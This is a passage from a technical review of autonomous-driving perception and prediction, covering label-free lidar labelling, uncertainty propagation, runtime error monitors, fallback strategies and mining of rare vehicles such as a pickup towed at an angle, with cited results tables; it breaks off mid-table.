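$$\sum_i d(\mathbf p_i + \mathbf f_i) + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i \neq j} \lVert \mathbf f_i - \mathbf f_j \rVert^2,$$

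where $d$ is the distance to the nearest point in the next sweep, $n$ is the number of points in the group and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The second term favours solutions in which the whole group moves alike. That is sensible for a car, but in a bus that is bending it pulls the motions of the two sections towards each other.

Next, the system discards points slower than 1 metre per second and clusters the rest twice, once by position and once by movement. Two points belong to the same object only if they fall into the same cluster both times. This separates a cyclist from a car overtaking closely. Things that travel together still merge, and in one of the paper's examples a pushchair and the pedestrian pushing it become one object. A tow truck and its load on a straight road would probably merge in the same way, which would bring back the problems of using a single box.

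The system then fits a box to each cluster, links the boxes over time and overlays the partial views of each object to estimate its full size. The resulting boxes serve as training labels. About 69 per cent of them match a real object, and they cover half of the real objects. A detector trained on these labels can still be better than the labels, because the false ones follow no consistent pattern for it to learn.

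To test the approach on unfamiliar objects, Najibi and colleagues withheld the human labels for one category at a time and replaced them with automatic labels. They treated pedestrians and cyclists as a single category.

| Human labels | Automatic labels for other moving objects | Vehicle AP | Pedestrian and cyclist AP | minADE | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | No | 97.5 | 0.0 | 2.12 m | 5.93 m |
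| Vehicles | Yes | 97.5 | 20.8 | 1.89 m | 4.79 m |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | No | 0.0 | 88.7 | 9.53 m | 22.31 m |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | Yes | 65.4 | 88.7 | 2.15 m | 5.55 m |

A detector trained with labels only for pedestrians and cyclists found no vehicles, even large ones close by. Adding automatic labels raised its average precision for vehicles to 65.4. For a detector trained with labels only for vehicles, adding automatic labels raised average precision for pedestrians and cyclists to only 20.8. One likely reason is that the automatic boxes tend to be too big, which matters more for small objects. If a box is half a metre too long and too wide, its overlap with a car of 4.5 by 1.9 metres is still 0.71, but its overlap with a pedestrian 0.8 metres square is 0.38, just below the 0.4 that the test required.

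The predictor gained even more than the detector. Trained only on pedestrians and cyclists, it underestimated the speed of vehicles and sometimes sent them along pedestrian crossings. With automatic labels for vehicles, its average error was 2.15 metres, almost the same as the 2.12 metres of a predictor trained on human-labelled vehicles alone. The researchers tested all the predictors on human-labelled data, so the results measure how well automatic labels work for training, but not how well a predictor copes with automatically generated boxes on the road.

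Both withheld categories are common in traffic, so the system had plenty of examples to label. Rarer objects, such as a ride-on mower or a pickup on a tow truck's hook, are a harder test. In one of the paper's failures, the automatic labels included a cyclist, but the trained detector had low confidence in it. Najibi and colleagues attribute this to the small number of cyclists in the data. The tendency that helps the detector ignore false labels can also make it ignore rare objects. The automatic labels might still help find rare shapes for people to label by hand.

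### When the box takes its angle from the motion

Najibi and colleagues' system cannot recognise the front of an object, so it aligns each box with the average movement of the object's points. "Heading" in these labels therefore means direction of travel. If a pickup is towed tail first in a straight line, its label has the front and rear reversed but gives the correct direction of travel. A predictor that moves every box along its labelled heading would forecast this tow correctly, so the 180-degree error would not cause its usual harm.

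A box parallel to the direction of travel fits poorly around a body that moves at an angle. The smallest such box around the pickup in the worked example measures 6.0 by 3.8 metres, about twice the pickup's area. It includes the corner in the next lane, which makes it safer than a box of normal size turned to face along the road. But it marks 6 metres of that lane as occupied instead of 2.3, and it doesn't record the lasting angle that a hitch model needs. Its overlap with the true box is 0.49, so Najibi and colleagues' test would count it as a correct detection.

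Their error analysis does not reveal this problem. They replaced the true position, size and orientation of the boxes with the automatic estimates, one at a time. The heading-weighted detection score fell from 46.1 to 39.7 with the estimated position or size, but only to 44.5 with the estimated orientation. Motion is a good guide to orientation in normal traffic, where vehicles face the way they move. Storing the body's axis separately from the velocity, as Fu and colleagues' tracker does, would be better for unusual vehicles.

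### Better measurements of motion

Flow networks trained on human labels estimate motion more accurately than label-free methods. In Najibi and colleagues' comparison, such a network had an average direction error of 3.6 degrees per point, against 27 degrees for their own label-free method. But labels derived from boxes have the same limits as the boxes. Waymo derived the scene-flow labels for its public dataset from the tracked boxes of labelled objects, so an object that nobody boxed has no motion of its own in the data, and if one box covers a whole bendy bus, the labels treat the bus as rigid.

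FMCW lidar, a newer type of sensor, uses the change in the returning light's frequency to measure how fast each point is approaching or receding, so it does not need to match points between sweeps. In *PriorMotion* (Qian, 2025), adding this speed to MotionNet's input cut the average error on a private benchmark from 1.07 to 0.89 metres for fast objects and from 0.50 to 0.43 metres for slow ones, while the error for stationary objects stayed at about 0.06 metres. For a car following the towed pickup, such a sensor would measure nearly all of the pickup's motion directly, regardless of its shape, category or heading. It would measure little of the motion if the pickup were crossing from one side to the other, because the distance to the sensor would hardly change.

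### Features without explicit objects

The remaining option is to pass the planner only learned features (embeddings), without boxes or cells. These features can represent a truck and its load as a pair in one scene and as separate vehicles in another, without anyone defining a category for a tow.

They are not guaranteed to, however, because a network trained on very few angled tows can ignore them with almost no increase in its training error. The failure may show only in how the car drives, for instance when it brakes late. Engineers can investigate by training a small additional network to recover the positions and angles of vehicles from the features. If it recovers the pickup's angle, the information was available and the fault probably lies in the later stages. If it does not, the features may have lost the angle, or the additional network may have been trained on too few tows to learn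 how to recover it.

Such faults are easier to catch in a hybrid design like Waymo's, which also keeps explicit objects. Engineers could add an occupancy grid to such a system and compare it with the explicit objects while the car is driving. If a predictor has turned the pickup's box to line up with the lane, about 14 occupied cells lie outside the box, in the lane that the car is about to use.

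## Predicting and planning when the inputs are doubtful

Predicting several paths for each vehicle allows for the driver's unknown intentions, but the predictor calculates them all from one estimate of the vehicle's position, heading and velocity. If that estimate is wrong, or the vehicle doesn't move in the direction it faces, the paths can all be wrong at once.

### Several paths from one false input

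In the towing example, the pickup moves at 10 metres per second with its body turned 20 degrees from its direction of travel. A predictor that moves vehicles along their axis can vary the speed from path to path, but the pickup drifts out of the next lane in every one. The planner receives six forecasts that agree on this drift, which makes it look certain.

The probabilities attached to the paths don't correct this, because they assume that the input is right. If $h$ stands for each heading the vehicle might have, the probability that the lane is blocked is

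$$P(\text{blocked}) = \sum_h P(h)\,P(\text{blocked} \mid h).$$

An ordinary predictor calculates the chance of a blocked lane using only the vehicle's most likely heading. If that heading is 95 per cent likely to be correct, and the lane has a 0.1 per cent chance of being blocked when it is, the planner receives a figure of 0.1 per cent. But if the lane is certain to be blocked when the heading is wrong, the true chance is about 5.1 per cent, roughly fifty times as high.

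The software could run the predictor once for each plausible heading and weight the results, for instance by the detector's flip probability. This doubles the computation for a vehicle with two plausible headings, and it helps only if the detector's estimated uncertainty is high when its heading is likely to be wrong.

### Passing the tracker's doubt to the predictor

A tracker with a Kalman filter calculates a covariance for each object, a matrix that describes how large the errors in the tracker's estimates are likely to be. Most predictors don't use it. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues, 2021) fed it into the predictor Trajectron++ along with the usual estimates.

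They argue that the extra input alone does not make forecasts more cautious. Training rewards the network for the probability it gives to the true position, and the reward is greatest when the network puts all the probability on that one point. They therefore added a second term to the loss. In simplified form,

$$L = -\log p(\mathbf y) + D\big(p,\ \mathcal N(\mathbf y, \Sigma)\big),$$

where $p$ is the forecast distribution, $\mathbf y$ the true future position and $\mathcal N(\mathbf y, \Sigma)$ a bell curve around it with the tracker's covariance $\Sigma$. The Bhattacharyya distance $D$ is zero when the two distributions coincide, so a forecast much narrower than the tracker's own doubt incurs a penalty.

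On nuScenes data with a real detector and tracker, the change reduced the final error after three seconds from 3.66 to 3.09 metres and made the forecasts less overconfident. The region within three standard deviations of a forecast should contain 99 per cent of true positions. It contained 21 per cent with the original Trajectron++ and 67 per cent with the new method. The remaining overconfidence may come from the balance of the two terms. In one dimension, a correctly centred forecast that is ten times narrower than the tracker's estimate gains 2.30 from the first term and loses only 0.81 to the second.

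The method also relies on the tracker's covariance, which is often wrong. *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) compares trackers' actual errors with the errors their covariances imply. A well-calibrated tracker would score in single figures on its measure. An established tracker, Poly-MOT, scored about $6 \times 10^{14}$, which suggests that its covariances imply almost no error in some quantities. The best-calibrated version of the paper's own tracker scored 20. Tuning all the noise settings for tracking accuracy raised accuracy from 73.5 to 73.8 but worsened the calibration score to 2,092. A team that tunes its tracker for accuracy alone can therefore pass misleading covariances to the predictor.

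Five years after Ivanovic's paper, Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, added doubt about which detection belongs to which track. If candidate detection $k$ has position $\boldsymbol\mu_k$, covariance $\Sigma_k$ and weight $w_k$, and $\boldsymbol\mu$ is the weighted average position, the total covariance is

$$\Sigma = \sum_k w_k \Sigma_k + \sum_k w_k(\boldsymbol\mu_k - \boldsymbol\mu)(\boldsymbol\mu_k - \boldsymbol\mu)^{\top}.$$

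The first sum covers imprecise detections and the second covers ambiguous matches. If a track could belong equally well to a tow truck or its load, and their centres are 5 metres apart, the second sum adds a standard deviation of 2.5 metres along the line between them.

The training method is also new. Tracking errors tend to drift, so a position that is too far left now will probably still be too far left a moment later. The researchers add errors of this kind to clean recordings and train a "student" network on the corrupted tracks. A "teacher" network, which is given the clean tracks, supplies a second target for the student's average forecast. The student is not trained to match the teacher's uncertainty, which would be too small for noisy inputs. The table gives results for one predictor, MART, on real tracker output from VIRAT, a set of surveillance videos.

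| Training | minADE | True positions inside the 95% region | Area of that region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tracks | 1.09 m | 75.5% | 11.2 m² |
| Clean tracks, with test inputs smoothed by a Kalman filter | 0.79 m | 72.3% | 3.7 m² |
| Output of the same tracker | 0.69 m | 83.9% | 2.9 m² |
| Clean tracks with drifting errors | 0.55 m | 98.1% | 7.0 m² |
| Drifting errors and a teacher | 0.43 m | 98.5% | 4.9 m² |

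The last method covers more true positions than the first with less than half the area, so it did not gain coverage simply by making its forecasts vaguer. However, the experiments involve only pedestrians and uncertainty in position, not heading. The method also does not deal with missed detections or with tracks that have already switched to the wrong person.

A covariance also poorly describes the uncertainty when a heading may be off by 180 degrees. The vehicle could face either of two opposite directions, and a single bell curve wide enough to include both would also include every sideways heading in between.

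Passing the detector's uncertainty to the predictor may not help with the towed pickup. A good detector can be rightly confident that the pickup's body points 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. In that case, the mistake is in the predictor's rule that vehicles move along their axis. A heading uncertainty of two degrees is too small to account for the 20-degree difference.

### How the planner uses the uncertainty

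Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, tested how uncertainty about an object's category affects planning. In simulation, they connected the same planner to two closely related predictors, HAICU and Trajectron++. Only HAICU receives the detector's probability for each object category. In one scene, the car swerves hard to avoid Trajectron++'s badly calibrated forecasts but stays smoothly in its lane with HAICU. Shah and colleagues conclude that the version with category probabilities copes better with complex scenes.

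Their planner takes a region that contains the other vehicle's centre with a chosen probability, enlarges it by the size of both vehicles, and keeps the car out of it. Overestimating the uncertainty makes this region too large. Before enlargement, a 95 per cent region extends 2.45 standard deviations to each side. Two cars 2 metres wide in the middle of neighbouring 3.6-metre lanes are 1.6 metres apart, so a sideways standard deviation above 0.65 metres would stop the car from ever driving alongside another.

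The planner also represents all vehicles as rectangles aligned with one another. It would therefore leave out the corner of a pickup angled at 20 degrees, however well the predictor described the uncertainty in the pickup's position.

### Comparing each forecast with what happens

A runtime check can find errors that the predictor gives no sign of. The software stores each forecast, waits half a second and measures how far the tracked vehicle is from its forecast position. If a vehicle moves at speed $v$ and the predictor sends it along an axis at an angle $\alpha$ to its true direction, the sideways error after time $t$ is

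$$e = v\,t\sin\alpha.$$

For the pickup, this error is 1.7 metres after half a second. The next forecast, a tenth of a second later, repeats the error in the same direction, and so does every forecast after it. By contrast, when a car swerves, the forecasts made before the swerve are wrong, but later ones start from the new motion.

A running total separates the two patterns. It adds up errors beyond an allowance $k$ and never falls below zero:

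$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + e_t - k).$$

The check raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $b$. The table uses an allowance of 0.5 metres, a threshold of 3 metres and ten comparisons a second. The second vehicle is a car that suddenly starts to move sideways at 2 metres per second.

| Comparison | Pickup: error | Pickup: total | Swerving car: error | Swerving car: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
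| 1 | 1.7 m | 1.2 m | 0.2 m | 0 m |
| 2 | 1.7 m | 2.4 m | 0.4 m | 0 m |
| 3 | 1.7 m | 3.6 m (alarm) | 0.6 m | 0.1 m |
| 4 | 1.7 m | 4.8 m | 0.8 m | 0.4 m |
| 5 | 1.7 m | 6.1 m | 1.0 m | 0.9 m |
| 6 | 1.7 m | 7.3 m | 0 m | 0.4 m |

The alarm comes 0.7 seconds after the first forecast of the pickup. Raising the threshold to 5 metres would delay it by another 0.2 seconds and make false alarms rarer.

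The settings have to suit slow vehicles too. At 3 metres per second, the pickup's error is only 0.51 metres after half a second, barely above the allowance, but 1.5 metres after one and a half seconds. A lane-following predictor would pass this check at any speed, because it gets the pickup's path nearly right and its only mistake is to rotate the pickup's box to align with the road. To catch that mistake, the software must also compare the predicted angle of the body, or the position of its corners, with later detections. It should use detections that the tracker has not adjusted to fit a model of normal driving.

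### Published detectors and their false alarms

A scene is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data a model was trained on. The predictor's own uncertainty estimate is a weak guide to whether a scene is out-of-distribution. In *Observability-Aligned Evidential Masked Pretraining for Reliable VRU Motion Prediction* (2026), a study of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, the correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error on unfamiliar data was between 0.44 and 0.47 for the fully trained models.

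*Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) monitors the forecast errors instead. It uses CUSUM (cumulative sum), a standard method from industrial quality control. CUSUM works like the running total above, but each step adds the logarithm of $g(e_t)/f(e_t)$, where $f$ describes how often an error of that size occurs in familiar scenes and $g$ how often in unfamiliar ones. If both are bell curves of the same width, this amounts to subtracting from each error an allowance halfway between the two average errors.

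A fixed threshold works poorly because forecasts are naturally worse in busy streets than on motorways. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that errors alternate between a low and a high range. The high range accounted for 6 to 42 per cent of cases, depending on the data and the predictor. Their detector estimates which range applies and adjusts its threshold to match. It raised an alarm 8.2 steps after a change when it had the error distribution of the unfamiliar scenes, and 12.4 steps after when it did not.

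The false-alarm rate was about 0.035 in both cases. The paper defines this rate as one divided by the average number of steps before a false alarm, so the detector gave a false alarm about every 29 steps, or every three seconds at ten steps a second. In a separate experiment that simulated switching between the two ranges, the detector took 11.2 steps to detect a switch and gave a false alarm about every 2,200 steps. That is still more than one false alarm every four minutes, and a car would monitor many vehicles at once.

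*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes a detector that examines pairs of consecutive errors, so it can also detect a change in how the errors follow one another. With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar cases, it wrongly flagged 24 per cent of familiar ones on motorways, 31 per cent in mixed urban traffic and 39 per cent in dense urban traffic, compared with 36, 43 and 51 per cent for the 2025 detector. In theory, as the threshold rises, the upper limit on the delay grows only in proportion, while the guaranteed average time before a false alarm grows exponentially.

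The published algorithm groups errors into blocks of 50, which would take five seconds to collect at ten errors a second. The reported delays of about 17 steps are shorter than one block, perhaps because the implementation uses a sliding window. Both detectors usually score a forecast by its average error over the whole predicted path, which for a three-second forecast is known only after three seconds. A check for towed vehicles should therefore use short forecasts.

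These false-alarm rates were measured on a harder problem than the towed pickup. To create unfamiliar scenes, the researchers shifted recorded tracks by half a metre on average and at most a metre, keeping speed and acceleration within normal limits. In the 2026 paper, these shifts raised the average forecast error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. The pickup's error is larger at short range and always has the same direction, a pattern these detectors don't use. A check designed for lasting sideways errors should therefore do better, though none of the three papers tests a towed vehicle.

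### Alarms that depend on the car's plan

Many wrong forecasts are harmless. If a vehicle turns away from the car's lane when the predictor expected it to go straight, the car has no reason to brake. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares costs instead of positions. The planner already assigns a cost to each sampled future, with higher costs for less safe outcomes. The detector later calculates the cost of what actually happened and raises an alarm if it is higher than nearly all the predicted costs. For example, if the car is about to use the next lane and a pickup stays there after every forecast showed it leaving, the detector would raise an alarm.

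Farid and colleagues tested the method on 2,568 forecast periods from simulated driving and labelled 3.5 per cent of them, about 90, as containing a harmful error. The last two columns below are calculated from their percentages.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | Missed | Correct alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost comparison, best threshold | 8.4% | 7.9% | 83 | 208 |
| Alarm only if four methods agree | 1.5% | 61.6% | 35 | 37 |
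| Alarm if any of the four responds | 15.2% | 8.7% | 82 | 377 |
| Alarm if a hostile driver could cause a collision | 23.7% | 7.2% | 84 | 587 |

Requiring agreement removes most of the false alarms, but the detector then misses more than half of the harmful errors. Even at the best threshold, seven alarms in ten are false, and the share would be higher on the road. If one forecast period in 10,000 contained a harmful error, the same detector would give about 900 false alarms for each correct one.

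One of the planner's costs in this test assumes that other vehicles continue in the direction they face. For the pickup, this cost would have the same error as the prediction, but the cost based on distance would still respond.

### Fallbacks and their costs

After an alarm, the 2025 detector resets its running total to zero. If the mismatch persists, the car could switch back and forth between predictors, since the total in the example would reach the threshold again after only three more comparisons. The software should keep checking the original predictor in the background and return to it only when its errors have stayed small for some time.

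The mildest response is to replace the flagged vehicle's forecast with one that assumes constant velocity, and keep its box at the observed angle. On a straight road, this predicts the pickup's motion correctly. If the alarm was false, however, the replacement forecast is worse than the original. In Shah and colleagues' test on data with category probabilities, constant velocity had a minFDE of 2.79 metres after three seconds, compared with 1.36 for HAICU. After eight seconds the two were close, at 12.2 and 11.8 metres.

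A more cautious method blocks off every place the vehicle could reach. If it can accelerate at up to $a$ in any direction, then after time $t$ its centre lies within $\tfrac12 a t^2$ of its constant-velocity position. This method doesn't need an estimate of the vehicle's heading. But if $a$ is 4 metres per second squared, the radius is 2 metres after one second and 18 after three. At that acceleration, an ordinary car in the next lane could close a 1.6-metre gap in 0.9 seconds, so a planner that used such regions for all traffic could hardly overtake anything. The last row of the table above shows the same problem, since it covers the case where other drivers act as adversaries.

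The car can also stay behind the flagged vehicle, even if that vehicle is in another lane. If the tow truck drives at 30 mph and the car would otherwise drive at 35, staying behind adds about 11 seconds per kilometre to the car's trip. Drivers behind the car lose the same time if they cannot pass.

Slowing down is a common last resort. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that rejects unsafe commands and makes the car follow its lane at reduced speed, while trying to preserve its chance of completing the trip. Beside the pickup, lane following is safe only if the car also slows below the tow truck's speed, because the corner leaves almost no room to pass. The driving software in *AutoAgent0* (2026) brakes when no available path passes its safety checks, but according to the paper, this braking lacks the assurance of a checked path.

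Braking can itself cause a collision. If two cars are travelling 12 metres apart at 10 metres per second and the first brakes to a stop, a second driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard will hit it, because the second car covers 15 metres before it starts to brake. Stopping also blocks the road. In a lane that carries 900 vehicles an hour, a two-minute stop holds up 30 of them for an average of a minute each.

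Guo and colleagues suggest returning control to a human driver, but a robotaxi may have nobody at the wheel. Its software can ask a remote assistant, who would recognise a tow immediately and could tell the car to stay behind it. The answer may not arrive in time, so the car must slow down while it waits. The number of assistants needed depends on the false-alarm rate. If each of 1,000 cars asks for help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, the work would occupy about eight people. If each car asks every four minutes, it would occupy 125.

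Wang and colleagues recommend judging how severe an unfamiliar situation is before choosing a fallback. A simple rule is to act when the probability of a collision exceeds the harm caused by the response divided by the harm of the collision it would prevent. Suppose a collision counts as ten hours of delay. Staying behind the tow for a kilometre adds 11 seconds, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a collision is above roughly one in 3,300. The two-minute stop delays other drivers by half an hour in total, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above one in 20. A system can therefore set a low alarm threshold for keeping its distance and a much higher one for stopping in the road.

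## Finding rare vehicles in driving records and training on them

Fallbacks protect a self-driving car when it meets a towed pickup that its predictor hasn't been trained to handle. To forecast the pickup's motion correctly, a learned predictor needs examples of such tows in its training data. A large fleet has probably recorded some, but people can't label every vehicle in millions of miles of driving, so engineers need a program that picks out the few recordings worth labeling.

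### Mining for rare objects

*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) describes a method developed at Waymo. It starts with a large pool of unlabelled recordings and a detector trained on a much smaller labelled set.

1. The detector runs over all the recordings. For each object it finds, the program cuts the matching patch out of the detector's internal top-down map and condenses it into ten numbers, the object's features.
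2. A second network, called a normalizing flow, learns how densely objects are packed in each part of this ten-dimensional space.
3. The program ranks the objects by density, lowest first.
4. Starting at the top of the list, a person checks that the object exists and labels its whole track, meaning its box in every frame. The program then drops all other detections that overlap the track and moves on, until the labelling budget runs out.
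5. An automatic labeller, which combines several frames and refines whole tracks, labels the remaining objects. Without these labels, training would treat the other vehicles in a frame as empty road.
6. The team retrains the detector on both kinds of label.

A normalizing flow is a reversible function $f$ that stretches and squeezes the feature space until the data follow a standard bell curve $\mathcal N$. The density at any point $\mathbf x$ then follows from

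$$\log p(\mathbf x) = \log \mathcal N(f(\mathbf x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial \mathbf x}\right|.$$

The last term corrects for the stretching, because points that $f$ spreads apart were originally closer together. Training adjusts $f$ to maximize the average of $\log p$ over the data. Suppose there is only one feature and $f$ doubles it. An ordinary car at 0 has a density of 0.80 and a rareness score, $-\log p$, of 0.2. A flatbed trailer at 1.5 has a density of 0.009 and a score of 4.7.

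Earlier researchers had little success with flows trained directly on images because these flows often assigned high probability to unfamiliar images. They respond mainly to local patterns of pixels. Training on a detector's features works better because those features place similar objects close together.

Jiang's team tested the method on 1,150 labelled scenes of 20 seconds each. They kept the human labels for a tenth of the training recordings and hid the rest. The dataset has no label for rarity, so they used size as a stand-in and counted vehicles of 7 metres or more as large. Each selection method in the table picked 1,268 tracks, about 3 per cent of the unlabelled tracks.

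| Selection method | Large vehicles among the chosen tracks |
|---|---|
| Random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement among five detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, ignoring distant objects and those with few lidar points | 24.6% |
| Low density | 30.6% |
| Low density, ignoring distant objects and those with few lidar points | 31.9% |

For the same labelling budget, selecting low-density objects finds about 390 large vehicles, compared with about 33 when selecting at random. The rarest objects in the dataset included flatbed trailers, a truck's loading ramp and a motorcycle underneath a trailer. Some were boxes that human labellers had drawn wrongly, so the method can also help find labelling errors.

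The detector's average precision on large vehicles was 43.6 when it was trained on human labels for a tenth of the recordings and automatic labels for the rest. Adding human labels for the mined 3 per cent of tracks raised it by 31 per cent, to about 57.1. A detector trained entirely on human labels reached 60.2, so labelling the mined 3 per cent closed about four-fifths of the gap, and labelling 6 per cent closed all of it.

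Matching full labelling is a modest target, however, because under a stricter overlap test the detector trained with full labelling scored 73.0 on all vehicles but only 17.8 on the 5 per cent with the highest rareness scores from the flow. Wrongly labelled boxes also get high rareness scores and may explain some of the gap, but the dataset, at less than six and a half hours, probably has too few rare vehicles.

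### Rare objects and hard objects

Jiang and colleagues distinguish between rare objects, which a detector can fail on because it has seen too few like them, and hard objects, which it can fail on because the sensors recorded too little of them. A flatbed trailer 15 metres away and covered in lidar points is rare, and training on more flatbeds will help. A car 70 metres away, half hidden behind a van and represented by six points, is hard even if it is a common model, because more training examples would not supply the missing sensor data.

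One experiment tested mining by error alone. It used the true labels, which no real mining system has, to find the tracks on which the detector was most wrong or least confident. Adding these tracks to the training data did not improve the detector, because most of them were hard. Using the true labels to choose the largest vehicles improved detection of large vehicles, but not of others.

Disagreement among detectors also mixes the two kinds of object. The team trained five detectors from different random starting points and measured the variance of the detectors' confidence scores for each object. They then discarded objects more than 50 metres away or with fewer than 200 lidar points. As the table shows, this filter nearly doubled the share of large vehicles.

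By this distinction, the Phoenix pickup was a rare case, and the San Francisco bus was a hard one because its front section was hidden. More recordings of similar situations would not have made that section visible, but they could still teach a predictor to rely on the rear section's braking.

### Rare categories

Some rare objects have their own category, so they are easy to find once someone has labelled them. Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, trained detectors on all 18 fine-grained categories in nuScenes instead of only the few common ones normally used. The most common category has 1,670 times as many labels as the rarest. One lidar detector had a mean average precision of 76.4 on categories with more than 50,000 labels and 3.5 on those with fewer than 5,000.

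The researchers trained the detector to give each object a fine category, a broad one and the label "object", so that a child also counts as a pedestrian. The detector can then use features learned from adults to recognize children, for whom it has few examples. This raised the score for the rarest group from 3.5 to 4.3. The researchers also discarded lidar detections that had no camera detection of the same category nearby, because lidar shows an object's position well but often gives too little detail to identify a small one. For another lidar detector, this filter raised the score for the middle group from 30.4 to 41.0, but for the rarest group only from 2.9 to 4.4.

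The camera filter could delete a correct lidar detection if the camera's detector fails to recognise a pickup hanging from a hook. Peri and colleagues also propose a score that gives partial credit for reasonable confusions, such as mistaking a child for an adult. They argue that detecting an object but misclassifying it is safer than missing it.

Better detection of rare categories would help with strollers or debris, but not with a towed pickup, because pickups are a common category. Only the towing is unusual, and a list of categories does not record it.

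### Searching by description

Vision-language models, which are trained on images and text, can describe an arrangement in words. *VLMine* (Ye, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) used one at Cruise to find unusual recordings. The model describes any uncommon road users in each camera image, and a language model condenses the description into keywords, such as "construction truck". The program counts how often each keyword occurs across the collection and scores each moment of driving by its rarest keyword. An average would hide one unusual vehicle on a busy street, where most keywords describe ordinary ones.

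Counting keywords matters because a model's estimate of what is uncommon comes from its training data, which may not match the fleet's recordings. Counting also reduces the harm from invented objects. The model reported nonexistent dogs in busy city streets so often that "dog" became a common keyword with a low score. Even wrong descriptions of strange objects can be useful, since an odd object tends to get an odd keyword. Other errors are more serious. In one image, the model mistook a yellow wall for a yellow truck, and in another it missed a fire engine.

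With 3 per cent of the unlabelled data added to training, the method had an average precision of 38.0 on vehicles at least 8 metres long, compared with 27.1 for the baseline. Average precision on all vehicles was nearly the same (63.0 and 62.5). Ye and colleagues call the baseline D-REM, which is Jiang's abbreviation for the density method, but they describe it as disagreement among five detectors. The comparison therefore does not show that using descriptions works better than using density.

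Disagreement among detectors favoured large vehicles, while the descriptions picked out unusual vehicles of ordinary size, such as a small dump truck and a detached trailer. To combine the two signals, Ye's team took every example that no other example beat on both scores, then repeated this with the remainder. This raised average precision on long vehicles slightly, to 39.3, and on pedestrians under 1.4 metres tall from 18.7 to 21.6.

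Engineers who know what they want can search for it directly. *SMc2f* (2026) describes a rapid shift from hand-written queries to plain-language ones. Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025), in *RefAV*, built a test with 10,000 plain-language queries on 1,000 short recordings. Their method uses a language model to turn each request into a program made of 28 simple functions, such as "turning" or "changing lanes", and the program filters the recorded tracks. This worked better than giving the request to an off-the-shelf vision-language model. But when the researchers used a language model to create the queries, it often reversed relationships, writing code for a car in front of a bicycle when the text described a bicycle in front of a car. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) objects that the code can differ each time it is generated and is run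 without verification.

*AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces such errors by running the code on real recordings and having the language model repair it based on what the code retrieves. Better functions brought the largest improvement, raising the score from 24.0 to 31.5 out of 100. Some check a relationship over many frames, so that errors in single headings matter less. Others query a vision-language model about things that boxes don't record, such as whether one object is attached to another. The score measures whether a search finds the right objects at the right times and tracks them correctly. The winner of the 2026 competition scored 38.5, so searches of this kind still miss a good deal.

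A search also requires someone to think of what to look for. Before December 2023, an engineer might not have thought to search for pickups towed backwards at an angle. Ranking by rarity doesn't require anyone to anticipate such cases.

### Generating variants of rare paths

A predictor may not learn from a few dozen examples, because they make up a tiny share of its training data. One remedy is to show them more often during training. Park, Surana and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Waymo motion data in *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model*. The repetition cut the average error on the hardest 1 per cent of cases from 4.81 to 4.30 metres, but the final error over all cases rose from 0.654 to 0.668 metres. They attribute the rise to overfitting, in which the network memorises irrelevant details of the repeated scenes.

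GALTraj creates new versions of difficult scenes. It trains the predictor for two-thirds of the usual time, then finds the vehicles with the largest forecast errors. A diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data step by step, generates new future paths for every road user in the scene. The badly predicted vehicle starts from its true path with a little noise added, which preserves the rare manoeuvre. Vehicles that interact strongly with it start from noisier versions of their true paths, and the rest start from pure noise, with penalties for leaving the road or colliding.

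GALTraj reduced the error on the hardest 1 per cent of cases to 3.43 metres and the final error over all cases to 0.558. On Argoverse 2, the error on the hardest cases fell from 4.47 to 3.76 metres. Generating scenes without these controls helped much less, leaving the error at 4.56 metres on the Waymo data. Each training pass through the data took under 36 per cent longer, and the finished predictor runs no slower.

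GALTraj selects scenes by prediction error. Selecting by error did not work for Jiang's detector, but the tasks differ. A recording contains the path that a badly predicted vehicle actually took, so the predictor can learn from it. Some prediction errors must still be irreducible, such as those caused by a driver who changes course without warning.

The method would need changes for a tow. If the diffusion model varies the truck's path independently of the pickup's, the two vehicles don't stay joined at the hitch, and the collision penalty may push them apart. It would be safer to vary only the truck's path and the angle of the pickup's wheels, then calculate the pickup's motion with the towing equation.

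### Teaching a predictor to separate rare paths from common ones

Another approach changes what the network learns from the existing data. *AMD* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) also trains the predictor on a contrastive task, in which it learns to give similar features to two versions of the same path and different features to different paths. The second version is made by simplifying the path, shifting it, deleting some points or keeping only a part. At intervals, *AMD* groups all paths into clusters by their features, then trains the predictor to make the features within each cluster more similar. Weights prevent large clusters of ordinary driving from dominating small clusters of rare manoeuvres.

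*SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) builds on this design. It scores each path for forecast error, collision risk and abrupt movement, and uses these scores to choose the most useful alteration. The table compares errors on nuScenes over two seconds. Of the other methods in SAIL's own comparison, which leaves out AMD, CSD performs best on the hardest cases.

| Method | Hardest 1%: average error | Hardest 1%: final error | All cases: average error | All cases: final error |
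|---|---|---|---|---|
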